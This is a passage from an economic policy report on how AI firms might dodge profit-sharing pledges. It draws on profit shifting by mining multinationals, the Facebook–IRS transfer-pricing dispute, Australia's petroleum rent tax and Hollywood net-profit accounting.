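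Moving profit reduces the consolidated figure only if the profit leaves the group. Maple could spin off the Irish company, and doing so might also put that company's profits in lower brackets. It could instead license the model for a low fee to a firm that never signed the pledge, or put the model into a joint venture in which Maple holds 30%. If Maple does not control the venture, its accounts normally include only its share of the venture's profit, so a venture that earns $10 billion adds $3 billion to the base and the other owners keep $7 billion. Maple would lose far more by giving $7 billion of profit to unrelated owners than the $700 million it would save on a 10% pledge. The greater risk to beneficiaries is a venture whose other owners are Maple's own shareholders or managers.

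Most research on profit shifting concerns transfers between companies in the same group, because governments care which country gets to tax the profit. This research still helps show how large firms respond to windfalls.

### Where oil and mining companies book a windfall

A jump in the copper price can double a mining company's profit in a year, even if the company opens no new mines. *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls* (Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler, 2026) uses such price jumps to find where 77 oil, gas and mining multinationals booked their extra profit between 2016 and 2023.

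The researchers relied on country-by-country reports, in which a large group tells its home tax authority how much profit, revenue, tax and staff it has in each country. These reports are confidential, but the researchers had access to French government files on French groups and on foreign groups with a French subsidiary. They added reports that 24 companies had published voluntarily, then matched all the reports to databases of who owns which mines and oil fields. The sample accounts for about a third of the profits of the world's listed extractive companies, and most of the firms are Western.

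The firms reported 76% of their profits in countries where they extracted something. But their profits in tax havens, a list that includes Ireland, Switzerland and Singapore as well as small islands, were large for the number of people who worked there:

| Type of country | Profit per employee | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with extraction | $583,000 | 33% |
| Tax havens | $781,000 | 6% |
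| Other countries | $333,000 | 20% |

A small office can run a valuable business, so high profit per employee does not prove that a firm has shifted profit. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler therefore looked at how profits responded when commodity prices changed. They identified each firm's main commodity from its revenue between 2010 and 2015, before the study period began. They could then compare copper firms with gold firms in years when only one of the two prices rose. Within each firm, they compared companies in tax havens with companies in non-haven countries where the firm extracted nothing. Neither kind of company owns a mine, so without profit shifting their profits should have responded to prices in much the same way.

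When the price of a firm's main commodity rose by 10%, profits in tax havens grew by about 5.5 percentage points more than in the comparison countries, where they barely changed.

Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler also estimated where each extra dollar of group profit went. About 21 cents appeared in tax havens, compared with an average of 12 cents per dollar of all profits, and about 89 cents appeared where the firm extracted the commodity. The estimate for everywhere else was a small negative figure that could easily be zero. When a group's total profit rose by 10%, the havens' share of it rose by about one percentage point, for example from 12% to 13%.

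The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The 95% confidence interval for the 21 cents runs from about 3 to 39 cents, so it includes the 12-cent average. The interval for the one-point rise runs from almost nothing to two points. But the extra growth in havens persisted when the researchers used a different list of havens or left out any single commodity. They also found no similar rise at the firms' headquarters, which suggests the firms were not simply centralising their profits.

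Some of the haven profit may be genuine. Swiss and Singaporean companies trade huge volumes of commodities, and a trading desk can earn more when prices swing. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler assume that a boom affects haven companies only through the rest of the group, because most havens have few natural resources. But companies in a haven without mines can still profit from trading. They themselves suggest that shipping explains an unusually large response in Greece.

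When prices fell, however, companies in extraction countries became more likely to report a loss, while those in havens did not. Payments under a local mining company's profit-sharing pledge would therefore reflect the group's losses in bad years but miss part of its profits in good years. They would shrink further if the company could deduct old losses from new profits.

### Why a larger windfall can be easier to move

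Economists usually assume that a firm shifts profit until the tax it saves on the last dollar equals the cost of hiding that dollar. Suppose it shifts an amount s, and Δτ is the gap between the tax rates at home and in the haven. It saves Δτ × s. In the standard model, the cost of hiding the money is

γs² / 2K

where γ measures how hard profit is to hide and K measures the firm's real activity, such as its staff and equipment. The cost rises with the square of s because a large discrepancy is much easier to notice than a small one. It falls with K because a bigger business has more genuine transactions in which to disguise an artificial one. The firm does best by shifting

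s = Δτ × K / γ

This formula does not include total profit, so if a boom doubles a mining company's profit but its mines and staff stay the same, the company should shift the same number of dollars as before, and the havens' share of the profit should halve.

In the data, the share rises instead, so Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler replaced K with total profit, π, raised to a power β. The firm then shifts (Δτ / γ) × π^β. If β is above 1, the amount shifted grows faster than profit. Their estimates imply a β of about 1.85. The table shows the difference this would make if a group with $1.2 billion of its $10 billion profit in havens doubled its profit to $20 billion.

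| Value of β | Profit in havens after the boom | Share of total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the standard model | $1.2 billion | 6% |
| 1 | $2.4 billion | 12% |
| 1.85 | $4.3 billion | 22% |

Extrapolating such an imprecise estimate to a doubling is a stretch, but the mechanism is plausible. A firm has to pay lawyers and set up a finance company in a tax haven whether it shifts $10 million or $10 billion, so some schemes are worthwhile only when profits are large. Volatile prices make it harder for auditors to spot an unusual one. Tax authorities do not hire more auditors every time the oil price rises, and a government already collecting more revenue may feel less need to pursue the rest. The study does not show which explanation matters most.

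The finding that 80 cents stayed in extraction countries may be the one that applies least to AI firms. A mining company cannot move a copper mine to a tax haven like Bermuda, and the country that hosts the mine can tax what comes out of the ground. An AI firm can transfer the rights to a model by contract and keep serving the same customers from the same data centres. Auditors can also check a copper invoice against a published price, but there is no published price for the exclusive right to a new model.

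Other differences could limit profit shifting by AI firms. An AI firm usually needs more computers and staff to earn much more money, so its profit and its real activity tend to grow together. In the standard model, that would keep the havens' share roughly constant. An AI windfall could also last long enough for governments to change their rules, whereas a commodity boom may end before the auditors arrive. AI profits are probably easier to move than mining profits, but the oil and mining data don't provide a reliable estimate of how much would move.

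### Facebook sells to its own subsidiary

In September 2010 Facebook, now called Meta, gave its Irish subsidiary the right to use its technology, brand and user relationships everywhere outside the United States and Canada. The two companies also agreed to share the cost of developing future versions, and each would own them in its own territory. The subsidiary would make annual payments for what already existed, based on the estimated value of those assets. A low estimate meant more income for the subsidiary and less for the American parent, which faced a 35% federal tax rate.

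Facebook put the value at $6.3 billion, which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) thought was far too low. Judge Cary Pugh recounts the dispute in the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). The last two figures below come from Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025).

| Valuation | Amount |
|---|---|
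| Facebook's original figure | $6.3 billion |
| IRS, in its 2016 tax notice | $13.88 billion |
| IRS, shortly before the 2020 trial | $21.15 billion |
| IRS, after the trial | $19.945 billion |
| Court's 2025 ruling, as Facebook applies it | $7.79 billion |
| Court's 2025 ruling, as the IRS applies it | $8.24 billion |

Pugh ruled in May 2025 that the IRS had chosen the right method but used unreasonable numbers. The method compares the subsidiary's estimated earnings from the deal with what it could earn from its best alternative, such as selling advertising for a commission. It then converts the difference into a present value, so the result depends on the earnings forecast.

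Both sides took their forecasts from the same 110-slide plan, which Facebook's managers had shown the board a month before the transfer. The finance team had expected revenue of about $8 billion in 2013. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wanted a target of $10 billion, so the team added $1.9 billion of "other revenue" from products that nobody had yet thought of. The IRS used the $10 billion forecast, while Facebook used a version without the extra revenue, which Pugh agreed was more reliable.

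The difference mattered more than it might seem. The plan included hardly any costs for the unknown products, which gave them an implied profit margin of more than 90%. Goldman Sachs, which was considering an investment in Facebook a few months later, was more cautious than either side:

| Revenue, in billions | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan with "other revenue" | $3.5 | $6.0 | $10.0 |
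| Plan without it | $3.5 | $5.9 | $8.1 |
| Goldman Sachs | $3.1 | $4.3 | $6.8 |
| What Facebook earned | $3.7 | $5.1 | $7.9 |

The forecast Pugh preferred was within 3% of the actual figure for 2013. But most of the value of a fast-growing business comes from later years, about which the forecasters had little evidence. Facebook's accountants extended the plan to 2020 and assumed that cash flow would grow by 3% a year after that. In the first three months of 2026, Meta's revenue was $56 billion, seven times its revenue for all of 2013.

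The discount rate left even more room for argument. Facebook's plan used rates from 12.5% to 17.5%, and its accountants used 17.7% for the technology in the Irish deal. A payment of $10 billion due in ten years is worth $3.1 billion today at 12.5% but only $2.0 billion at 17.7%, so choosing the higher rate cuts the value by about a third without any false claim about the business.

Neither side got what it wanted from the ruling, but Facebook came much closer. Even by the IRS's calculation, the court's method raises Facebook's original valuation by only 31%. The parties were still arguing over the calculation in October 2025, and the court had not entered a final decision by the spring of 2026. Either side can appeal once it does.

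The IRS's first valuation added only about $85 million to the parent's income for 2010, but the same valuation determined payments in later years. The subsidiary paid its parent more than $14 billion in royalties and development costs between 2010 and 2016, according to International Tax Review's *The IRS takes Facebook to court over its Irish tax structure*.

### Setting the price again with hindsight

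The IRS had already lost most of two similar arguments, against the software company Veritas and against Amazon. Yet Curtis, Avi-Yonah and Chamberlain argue in *Facebook Decision Enables IRS to Seek CWI Enforcement Against Meta* (2025) that winning this case may do Facebook little good. American law requires the income from a transferred intangible asset to be "commensurate with the income attributable to the intangible". The rules that implement this sometimes let the IRS disregard the original forecast. Broadly, it can reset the payments if the subsidiary's profits turn out to be worth more than one and a half times what it invested, with both measured in present value.

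In September 2025, four months after the ruling, the IRS sent Meta a bill for almost $16 billion in tax and penalties for 2017 to 2019. The largest part concerns the same 2010 transfer. In December, Meta asked the Tax Court to cancel the bill. TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025) reports Meta's argument that the May ruling had already settled the matter and that the new adjustments violate the arm's-length standard, under which related companies should charge each other what unrelated companies would. In September 2026 the IRS was still defending its rules in court, according to Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*.

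Meta's objection has some force. An unrelated buyer of the rights in 2010 would have risked losing its money, and would expect to keep the gain if the business did well. Some of that gain also came from later work that the subsidiary helped pay for. Only the IRS can use the rule, so Meta could not have asked for a lower price if Facebook had failed. But unrelated companies that cannot agree on what an asset is worth often choose a royalty that rises with sales, which also lets later results determine the price. The IRS can reasonably say that a parent giving up its most valuable asset would have insisted on something similar.

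A pledge could contain a similar term, but to enforce it the beneficiaries would need the kind of information that the IRS got only by using its legal powers. The evidence in the Facebook case included board slides and an email in which Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, gave her "pure gut" forecast. Even with such evidence, the court did not rule on the 2010 transfer until 2025.

### Selling a model before anyone knows its worth

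Pugh wrote that comparable deals between unrelated parties for highly profitable intangible assets "simply do not occur in normal business settings". Facebook would never have sold a competitor the right to run its network in most of the world. An AI firm is just as unlikely to sell a rival permanent rights to its best unreleased model, so an auditor would have no similar sale to check the price against.

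An early transfer can defeat a pledge even when the price is fair. Suppose Maple's American parent owns an unfinished model that has a 5% chance of being worth $400 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. It sells the model to the Irish subsidiary for its expected value, $20 billion. A tax authority that taxes all profit at a flat rate loses little on average, because it taxes a guaranteed $20 billion instead of a 5% chance of $400 billion. But suppose the parent alone has pledged a share of any annual profit above $125 billion, roughly where payments under the Windfall Clause would begin today. Without the sale, the parent would have a 5% chance of owing a great deal, but with it the parent makes a profit of $20 billion and owes nothing, even if the model succeeds.

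The arm's-length standard therefore does little to protect a pledge with a high threshold. The beneficiaries are owed money only in the rare case that the firm becomes enormously rich, but a fair price averages that case with all the others. Basing the pledge on the whole group's profit solves the problem for as long as the subsidiary remains in the group.

AI models raise further pricing problems. A model may go out of date within months, which would justify a low price, but the data and methods behind it may also give its owner a head start on the next one. Facebook's deal combined existing technology with a share in future versions. An AI group could likewise offer a buyer the current model together with a share in developing its successors, and that share might be worth far more than the current model.

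### What governments have tried

Country-by-country reporting, which the OECD introduced in 2016, covers groups with annual revenue above €750 million. The reports help a tax authority spot a company with three employees and $2 billion of profit, but the authority can't determine the right transfer prices from them. Beneficiaries of a pledge would not normally see the reports. European Union rules now require large groups to publish a less detailed version, and many companies must publish their first by the end of 2026.

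New American accounting rules also require companies to disclose where they pay income tax. In January 2026 Meta disclosed for the first time that it had paid $567 million in Ireland, $884 million in Brazil and $652 million in India in a year (Bloomberg Tax, *Meta Platforms Reveals First Foreign Corporate Tax Bills*, 2026). These figures do not show how much profit Meta booked in each country, because tax rates and deductions differ.

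Governments have also tried to make tax havens less attractive. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15%, again for groups with revenue of at least €750 million, and dozens have since put it into law. The tax is calculated separately for each country where a group operates. If a group books $1 billion of profit in a haven that taxes it at 6%, another government can collect the missing 9%, or $90 million. (The real calculation allows a deduction for staff and equipment.) Many havens now collect the money themselves instead.

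In January 2026 the OECD agreed that other countries would not collect the missing tax on the worldwide profits of groups based in the United States, which has minimum taxes of its own. A country can still apply the 15% rate to profits that American groups book there. So if Maple's Irish subsidiary paid less than 15%, Ireland could collect the difference, but France could not.

None of this would protect a pledge tied to one company, because the pledge creates a reason to move profit even when tax rates are equal. If Maple's parent pays 21% in America and the subsidiary pays 15% in Ireland, the firm saves 6 cents on each dollar it moves. A pledge of 20% of the parent's own profit would raise the saving to 26 cents, ignoring any tax relief on the payment. Under the standard model, Maple would then move more than four times as much profit. A pledge of 20% of consolidated profit would leave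 the saving at 6 cents.

Recent windfall taxes had a similar weakness. After energy prices rose in 2022, the European Union told its members to tax the excess profits of fossil fuel companies at 33% or more, and many members taxed only profits booked locally. *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (Chiocchetti, Moreau-Kastler and colleagues, 2026) reports that France expected to raise about €200 million but received €69 million. Spain taxed revenue instead and raised about €1.1 billion. France's shortfall shows how badly a government can misjudge the yield of a windfall tax, but the comparison with Spain does not show how much profit the companies had shifted, because the two countries have different energy companies and taxed different things.

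Chiocchetti and colleagues recommend dividing a group's worldwide profit among countries by a formula. If Maple made 40% of its sales in the United States, the American government would tax $4 billion of its $10 billion profit, regardless of the fee the parent paid the Irish subsidiary. The formula could use staff or production instead of sales, but a firm can move those more easily than it can move its customers.

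American states already divide companies' profits in this way. Countries have made little progress towards doing the same, partly because any formula would reduce some countries' revenue. The OECD drafted a limited version that would divide part of the profits of the largest and most profitable groups among countries according to sales, but it has not come into force.

Chiocchetti and colleagues suggest instead taxing the rise in a company's market value, which does not depend on where the company books its profit. Maple's share price would reflect what investors expected from both the Irish subsidiary and the parent. Governments would still need a formula to divide the proceeds.

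A pledge avoids the hardest part of these proposals, which is deciding how much of Maple's profit belongs to America and how much to Ireland. If one body receives the money for the whole world, the payment can be calculated from Maple's consolidated profit. But once profit leaves the group, a government can still tax the joint venture in which Maple holds 30%, or the outsider that licensed the model, because its laws apply to them too, whereas the beneficiaries have a contract only with Maple.

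## Reinvestment and delay: Australia's petroleum rent tax and AI firms' spending

A firm can also keep its earnings inside the group. If it spends all of them on research and computing, it owes nothing under a pledge based on profit, even if the accounts are honest and the spending is sensible. Australia has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because its tax on offshore oil and gas lets companies recover their spending, with interest, before they owe anything.

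The petroleum resource rent tax took effect in 1988. Each project adds up its receipts, subtracts what it has spent on exploration, construction and running costs, and pays 40% of the remainder. A company deducts the whole cost of a platform at once instead of spreading it over the platform's life. If its deductions exceed its receipts, it carries the unused part forward and increases it each year by a set percentage, the "uplift". (Sums relating to the Australian tax are in Australian dollars.)

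### How $10 billion becomes $40 billion

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a gas project and waits ten years for the first gas. If the uplift is 15% a year, its deductions grow to

$10 billion × 1.15¹⁰ = $40.5 billion

The project then earns $5 billion a year after running costs. But 15% of $40.5 billion is $6.1 billion, so the deductions grow faster than the project can use them, and the company never owes any rent tax.

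| Annual uplift | Deductions after ten years | First year of production in which tax is due |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16.3 billion | Year 4 |
| 8% | $21.6 billion | Year 6 |
| 10% | $25.9 billion | Year 8 |
| 15% | $40.5 billion | Never |

The uplift works as a threshold rate of return. Over 30 years of production, this project would earn its investors between 13% and 14% a year, which many would consider a good return, but with an uplift of 15% it has no taxable surplus.

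Most spending has received an uplift below 15%. According to *Petroleum Resource Rent Tax* (2023), a review by Australia's Treasury, the usual rate is the government's long-term bond rate plus five percentage points, which has been between 6% and 10% since 2011. Recent exploration spending used to receive the bond rate plus 15 points.

The order in which a company uses its deductions can affect when it first pays tax. Treasury's *Petroleum Resource Rent Tax Review* (2017), led by the economist Mike Callaghan, modelled a hypothetical gas project under rules that made companies deduct their general spending before their exploration spending. The exploration deductions kept growing at the higher rate, so the project first paid tax in year 36. With the order reversed, it first paid in year 18. The review also warned that having several rates gave companies a reason to misclassify their spending.

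### The $237 billion stockpile

According to Treasury's 2017 review, the industry's unused deductions grew from $18 billion in 2011–12 to $188 billion three years later and $237 billion by 2015–16. Compounding explains only part of this growth. A project reports its deductions when it starts selling, so many years of spending can enter the statistics at once. In 2012 the government also extended the tax to onshore projects and to the North West Shelf, a large offshore project that already paid royalties. Deductions available only to these newly covered projects made up about 44% of the 2015–16 total.

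Those projects could deduct their own market value when they joined, including the value of the gas still underground. A project's market value reflects the profits investors expect from it, so this deduction exempted most of the profit the tax was meant to reach. In the reviewers' model, the projects paid nothing before 2050, even with oil at US$100 a barrel. If an AI firm worth $1 trillion signed a pledge on similar terms, it would owe nothing on its first $1 trillion of profit.

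Projects that export liquefied natural gas (LNG) have been slow to pay rent tax because they are expensive and take years to build. In 2020–21, companies paid the tax on only six of the 33 projects in the system. In its 2023 review, Treasury expected most LNG projects to pay little before 2030. It estimated that the five main ones would pay $53 billion by mid-2050, while the forecast in the 2017 review was $106 billion for the whole industry. Construction had cost more than expected, and deductions had kept compounding.

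The estimate also depends heavily on the oil price, because most LNG contracts are linked to it. If oil is about 15% cheaper, the estimate drops from $53 billion to $20 billion.

### What the 2023 cap changed

The government first lowered the uplift, deciding in 2018 to cut the rate on exploration spending to the bond rate plus five percentage points, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Australia makes changes to petroleum resource rent tax* (2018). A 2019 law put the lower rates into effect and removed onshore projects from the tax (Treasury, 2019). But by then the LNG projects had built up very large deductions.

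Since 1 July 2023, Australia has capped the deductions an LNG project can use in a year at 90% of its receipts. The project pays 40% tax on the rest, so it owes at least 4% of its receipts. The cap does not apply during a project's first seven years of production. The company can carry forward unused deductions, but they grow only at the bond rate. Parliament passed the cap in the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Tax Accountability and Fairness) Act 2024*.

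The cap on deductions mostly brings tax payments forward. Treasury estimated that it would add $7 billion to tax revenue by mid-2034 but only $3.7 billion by mid-2050, because companies would use the postponed deductions later.

In its first year, the cap raised the number of companies paying from 11 to 16, but total rent tax fell from $1.87 billion to $1.48 billion. The Australian Taxation Office's *Large companies continue to pay record levels of tax* attributes the fall to cheaper oil, declining production and the cost of closing old projects. *Share of large companies paying income tax reaches record high* (Leigh and Mulino, 2026) reports a 26% rise in rent tax for 2024–25, with a record 21 companies paying. That brought the total back to about $1.87 billion. Oil and gas companies paid $10.6 billion in ordinary company tax that year.

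Ward (2026), in *Passing the gas. Twelve years of tax data show Australia's loss*, objects that 90% of the value of offshore gas production is still not subject to rent tax. This is true only of projects whose deductions reach the cap, since a project with fewer deductions pays tax on more than a tenth of its receipts. But the minimum payment is small, and it is based on the gas's value before liquefaction. No market sale takes place at that point, so a formula sets the price, and Treasury found that the formula undervalued the gas.

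Campaigners want a 25% tax on gas exports, which companies could not reduce by spending more. The government had rejected the idea by August 2026, according to Independent Australia's *The natural gas tax battle has been lost but the war grinds on*. In November, 60 economists urged the government to adopt that tax or something similar, according to The Point's *60 leading economists urge Albanese government to tax gas exports* (2026). The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for the tax. The government's bill would make producers reserve gas for Australian buyers, up to the equivalent of 20% of their exports. The bill was under pressure in the Senate in mid-November, according to The Point's *All gas, no consensus* (2026).

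### The case for taxing only the surplus

Some of the delay is deliberate, because the tax is meant to fall on economic rent, which is profit beyond what investors need to make a project worthwhile. Suppose a company needs a return of at least 10% and can spend $1,000 on a gas project now to receive $1,100 in a year. A royalty of 10% of revenue would take $110, so the company would leave the gas in the ground. If the government instead paid 40% of the cost and took 40% of the receipts, the company would put in $600 and receive $660, still a return of 10%.

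The rent tax is designed to copy that partnership without paying cash to companies that are losing money. The company instead gets its 40% later, as a deduction, and the uplift compensates it for waiting.

Oil and gas companies argue that the uplift should match the return investors demand from a risky project. Treasury's 2017 review argues that the uplift need only cover the risk that a company can never use its deductions, and that nearly all developed projects would use deductions growing at the bond rate. The review's argument is stronger, because a deduction that a company will almost certainly use is more like a government bond than a share in a gas field. A higher uplift lets companies keep part of the surplus that the tax is supposed to collect.

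The industry also argues that marginal projects create jobs and pay other taxes. Its lobby group, Australian Energy Producers (2025), forecast from its own survey that companies would pay a total of $21.9 billion in taxes and royalties for 2024–25. The industry opposed the rent tax in the 1980s because it thought the tax would discourage investment, but by 2017 companies were telling the reviewers that it had helped to attract investment.

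### Anthropic's $800 billion

An AI firm could reasonably ask for similar treatment. Its investors risk huge sums on models that may fail, and a pledge based on revenue would take money from a firm that had not yet recovered its costs.

But the costs could keep growing for a long time. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. That is almost twelve years of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it will have to pay most of this from future sales or new funding. The commitments do not reduce its profit yet, because the firm records computing power as an expense only as it uses it. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in its October filing that it expected that "our losses will continue" as it invested in growth.

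OpenAI has also made large commitments, including its 2025 promise to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. If a profit-sharing pledge let OpenAI carry forward its 2025 operating loss, the first $20.9 billion of later profit would be exempt. With a 15% annual uplift, the exemption would grow to $84.6 billion in ten years.

Neither firm has promised a share of its profits, and both have ordinary reasons to spend. Customers want more computing power than Anthropic has, which is why it rented so much at short notice in the third quarter. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A firm that stopped investing to share its profits might soon become unprofitable.

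A successful gas project should eventually run out of deductions, unless the uplift is too high, because construction ends and the wells keep producing. The Australian tax also treats each project separately, so a company cannot deduct the cost of building a new platform from the receipts of an unrelated field. (Exploration costs are an exception.) A pledge based on a whole company's profit has no such boundary. When one model starts to make money, the firm can deduct the cost of training the next, which may be several times larger. (Building its own data centres delays payment less, because depreciation spreads their cost.)

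A drafter could try to measure the profit from each model separately, but the same chips may serve customers in the afternoon and train a new model overnight. The firm would have to decide how to divide the cost between the two uses. Chevron similarly told Treasury that any division of a single gas sale between several fields might be arbitrary.

### What a delayed payment is worth

A payment of F dollars due in n years is worth

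F / (1 + r)ⁿ

today, where r is the discount rate, the return that the money could earn in the meantime. The table shows what one dollar is worth at two rates. Its last two rows use the dates from the hypothetical gas project.

| Delay | Value today at 5% | Value today at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 78 cents | 62 cents |
| 10 years | 61 cents | 39 cents |
| 18 years | 42 cents | 18 cents |
| 36 years | 17 cents | 3 cents |

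When a payment is delayed, a firm that needs a 10% return on its capital gains more than a public body that discounts at 5% loses, so both can benefit if the firm pays suitable interest. If the firm postponed $1 billion for ten years at 7% annual interest, it would pay $1.97 billion. In present value, that would cost the firm $760 million but be worth $1.21 billion to the public body. Under the Australian tax, the interest benefits the company instead, because it increases the company's deductions.

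The public can also gain from delayed payments that earn no interest, if the firm invests well. Elm, an invented AI firm, could make $10 billion a year if it stopped expanding, and it has pledged 10% of its profits. For now it spends all that money on research, so it reports no profit and owes nothing. The table shows what the pledge is worth today, discounted at 10% a year, if Elm stops expanding after a given time and then makes a constant annual profit.

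| Years of reinvestment | Value if each dollar adds 20 cents to annual profit | Value if each dollar adds 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 10 | $23.9 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 20 | $57 billion | $3.9 billion |

When Elm's research earns 20%, ten years of waiting more than doubles the value of the pledge. But the same reasoning applies in year ten and in year twenty. As long as Elm can find such good investments, it can argue that the public should wait another year, and the public receives nothing.

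The discounting in these figures also doesn't account for when people need the money. Someone who loses a job to AI in 2030 cannot pay that year's rent with money due in 2050. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it defended removing the cap on its investors' returns by saying that its nonprofit would have money before AGI arrived.

### Would the firm have spent the money anyway?

Spending counts as real investment if the firm would have made it at the same time without a pledge, and as avoidance if the firm made it only to reduce a payment.

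Suppose Elm is considering a $100 million research project that will bring in profits worth $95 million in today's money. Without a pledge, Elm would turn the project down. It would still lose money under a 10% pledge. The deduction would reduce Elm's cost to $90 million, but the pledge would also take a tenth of the returns, leaving $85.5 million.

The project becomes worthwhile if the pledge doesn't apply to its returns, for instance because they arrive in a year when profit is below the threshold, after the pledge has expired, or in a company outside the group. Elm then spends $90 million and keeps $95 million. If the pledge took 50% of profits, Elm would gain from any such project worth more than $50 million.

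The beneficiaries could apply this test only if they knew that Elm expected $95 million. If its managers had forecast $105 million, the same project would have been a sound investment. Nobody can forecast the profits from AI research to within 10%. Managers may also have several motives at once, such as beating a rival and keeping profit below the threshold until next year.

Australian officials ran into this problem even with the tax office's help. Some gas companies privately shared models with Treasury in which the reforms it was considering made new projects too unprofitable to build. Treasury could not verify the models. It had no access to the companies' commercial contracts, so it relied partly on estimates from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The beneficiaries of a pledge would normally have less information than Treasury did.

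They could still look for warning signs, such as purchases from a related party or spending that jumps just before the end of each accounting year. Neither sign would show whether a $50 billion data centre was a good idea. Its results might not settle the question either, since a reasonable investment can fail and a project that managers began in order to avoid a payment can become very profitable.

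## Film profit shares and company-sale earn-outs: when the payer runs the business

Courts have judged motives like these for decades, because writers, actors and company founders often accept a share of future results from a business that the payer will run. The payer keeps the books, decides what to spend and sometimes sells the product to itself.

### How a hit film loses money

In a Hollywood contract, "net profits" means what is left after deductions that the contract defines. *Under the Spotlight* (2018), a student thesis, describes Hollywood accounting as inflating expenses to avoid paying profit shares. A studio can often do this without misstating anything, because the contract lets it charge the film more than it spent.

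The studio starts with its receipts, which include the part of the ticket price that cinemas pass on, known as rentals. A typical contract then makes these deductions in order:

1. A distribution fee, often 30% of receipts or more, whatever distribution really costs.
2. Distribution expenses such as advertising, plus 10% of the advertising bill for overhead.
3. Interest on any production cost that the film has not yet repaid.
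4. The production cost, plus 15% for the studio's overhead.

If a star has a right to part of the receipts, that payment counts as a cost too.

Suppose a studio spends $50 million making a film and $40 million advertising it. The film brings in $150 million, of which the star gets 10%. The second column shows the calculation under the contract, and the third shows what the studio actually spent, including a fair share of its staff and office costs.

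| | Contract | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | $150 million | $150 million |
| Distribution | $45 million | $10 million |
| Advertising | $44 million | $40 million |
| Interest | $8 million | $4 million |
| Production | $57.5 million | $55 million |
| Star's share | $15 million | $15 million |
| Result | loss of $19.5 million | profit of $26 million |

A writer with 10% of net profits gets nothing, while somebody with just 1% of receipts gets $1.5 million.

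The order of the deductions matters because it affects the interest. The first $63 million or so of receipts goes to the distribution fee and the advertising. By then the studio has collected more than the film cost to make, but the statement shows none of that cost as repaid, so interest keeps building on the full amount. Further receipts help the writer slowly, because 30 cents of each extra dollar goes to the fee and 10 cents to the star. At that rate, the film needs another $32.5 million of receipts to break even, assuming no more advertising or interest.

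Studios reply that most films lose money and that the hits have to pay for them. That is a reasonable way to run a studio, and the writer has usually received a fee in advance and risked no money. But it means a share of a film's "net profits" is not a share of what the studio earned from the film.

### Buchwald v. Paramount

In 1983 the humorist Art Buchwald sold Paramount an eight-page story about an African king who comes to the United States. Five years later the studio released *Coming to America* and credited the story to its star, Eddie Murphy. Buchwald and the producer Alain Bernheim sued. Judge Harvey Schneider ruled that the film was based on Buchwald's story, so Paramount owed the two men between 19% and 40% of net profits under their contract, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported.

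Paramount said there were no profits. Audiences had paid nearly $290 million for tickets worldwide and about $125 million had reached the studio, but its statement showed a deficit of about $18 million. Murphy's contract gave him a salary of $8 million and 15% of the rentals, and Paramount had paid his production company more than $13 million. These figures come from ledgers that an appeals court ordered Paramount to open, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Murphy Movie Made Millions But Stayed in Red, Studio Ledgers Say*.

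Paramount defended its formula by arguing that hits had to subsidise flops. Schneider called both sides' evidence "ephemeral" and warned that he might send his own expert to examine the studio's books, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buchwald-Case Warning* (1990). Paramount then dropped the argument.

In December 1990 Schneider held that parts of the formula were unconscionable, meaning too one-sided for a court to enforce. Buchwald had signed Paramount's standard contract without any real negotiation, which counted against the studio, according to the case-summary service Quimbee. Schneider objected to overhead charges unrelated to the studio's actual overhead, to interest on that overhead, and to an interest rate out of proportion to the studio's own cost of funds.

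The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that one entertainment lawyer compared the ruling to "Romania declaring independence". The ruling changed less than he expected because Schneider let the distribution fee stand. That fee is usually the largest of the charges that exceed real costs. If the studio in the example could charge only its real overhead and interest, the film would still show a $9 million loss.

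Schneider eventually awarded Bernheim $750,000 and Buchwald $150,000, less than their lawyers' time had cost. Paramount appealed and then settled, so no higher court ruled on his decision, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. In 1994 another Los Angeles judge rejected a similar claim by two producers of *Batman*. The film had taken more than $400 million at the box office but, by Warner Bros.' figures, had made no net profit.

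### When the studio is its own customer

Murphy's contract shows why stars ask for a share of gross revenue. He didn't have to argue about overhead or interest, and his auditors only had to check what the studio received. Few people have enough bargaining power to get such terms, and a studio that gave them to everyone might lose money on a successful film.

A share of revenue still depends on the price the studio charges, which is easy to manipulate when the buyer belongs to the same group. A Fox studio made the crime series *Bones*, which ran on Fox's television network from 2005 to 2017. The actors Emily Deschanel and David Boreanaz, the producer Barry Josephson and the novelist Kathy Reichs were all entitled to a share of the show's profits. They claimed that the studio had licensed *Bones* too cheaply to Fox's own network and to Hulu, a streaming service that Fox partly owned. If the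 four had held 20% between them, each $1 million cut from the network's licence fee would have cost them $200,000, while the Fox group as a whole would have lost nothing.

In February 2019 the arbitrator Peter Lichtman, a retired judge, found that Fox had committed fraud. The Hulu deal alone had cost the four $10 million, according to TheWrap's *Fox Slapped With $179 Million Judgment in Battle Over ‘Bones’ Profits*. Lichtman awarded $32.8 million in actual damages and about $128 million in punitive damages, which was five times $25.7 million of losses, according to Lowe Law's *$174 MILLION AWARDED TO “BONES” CAST FROM FOX*. Interest and legal fees brought the total to almost $179 million.

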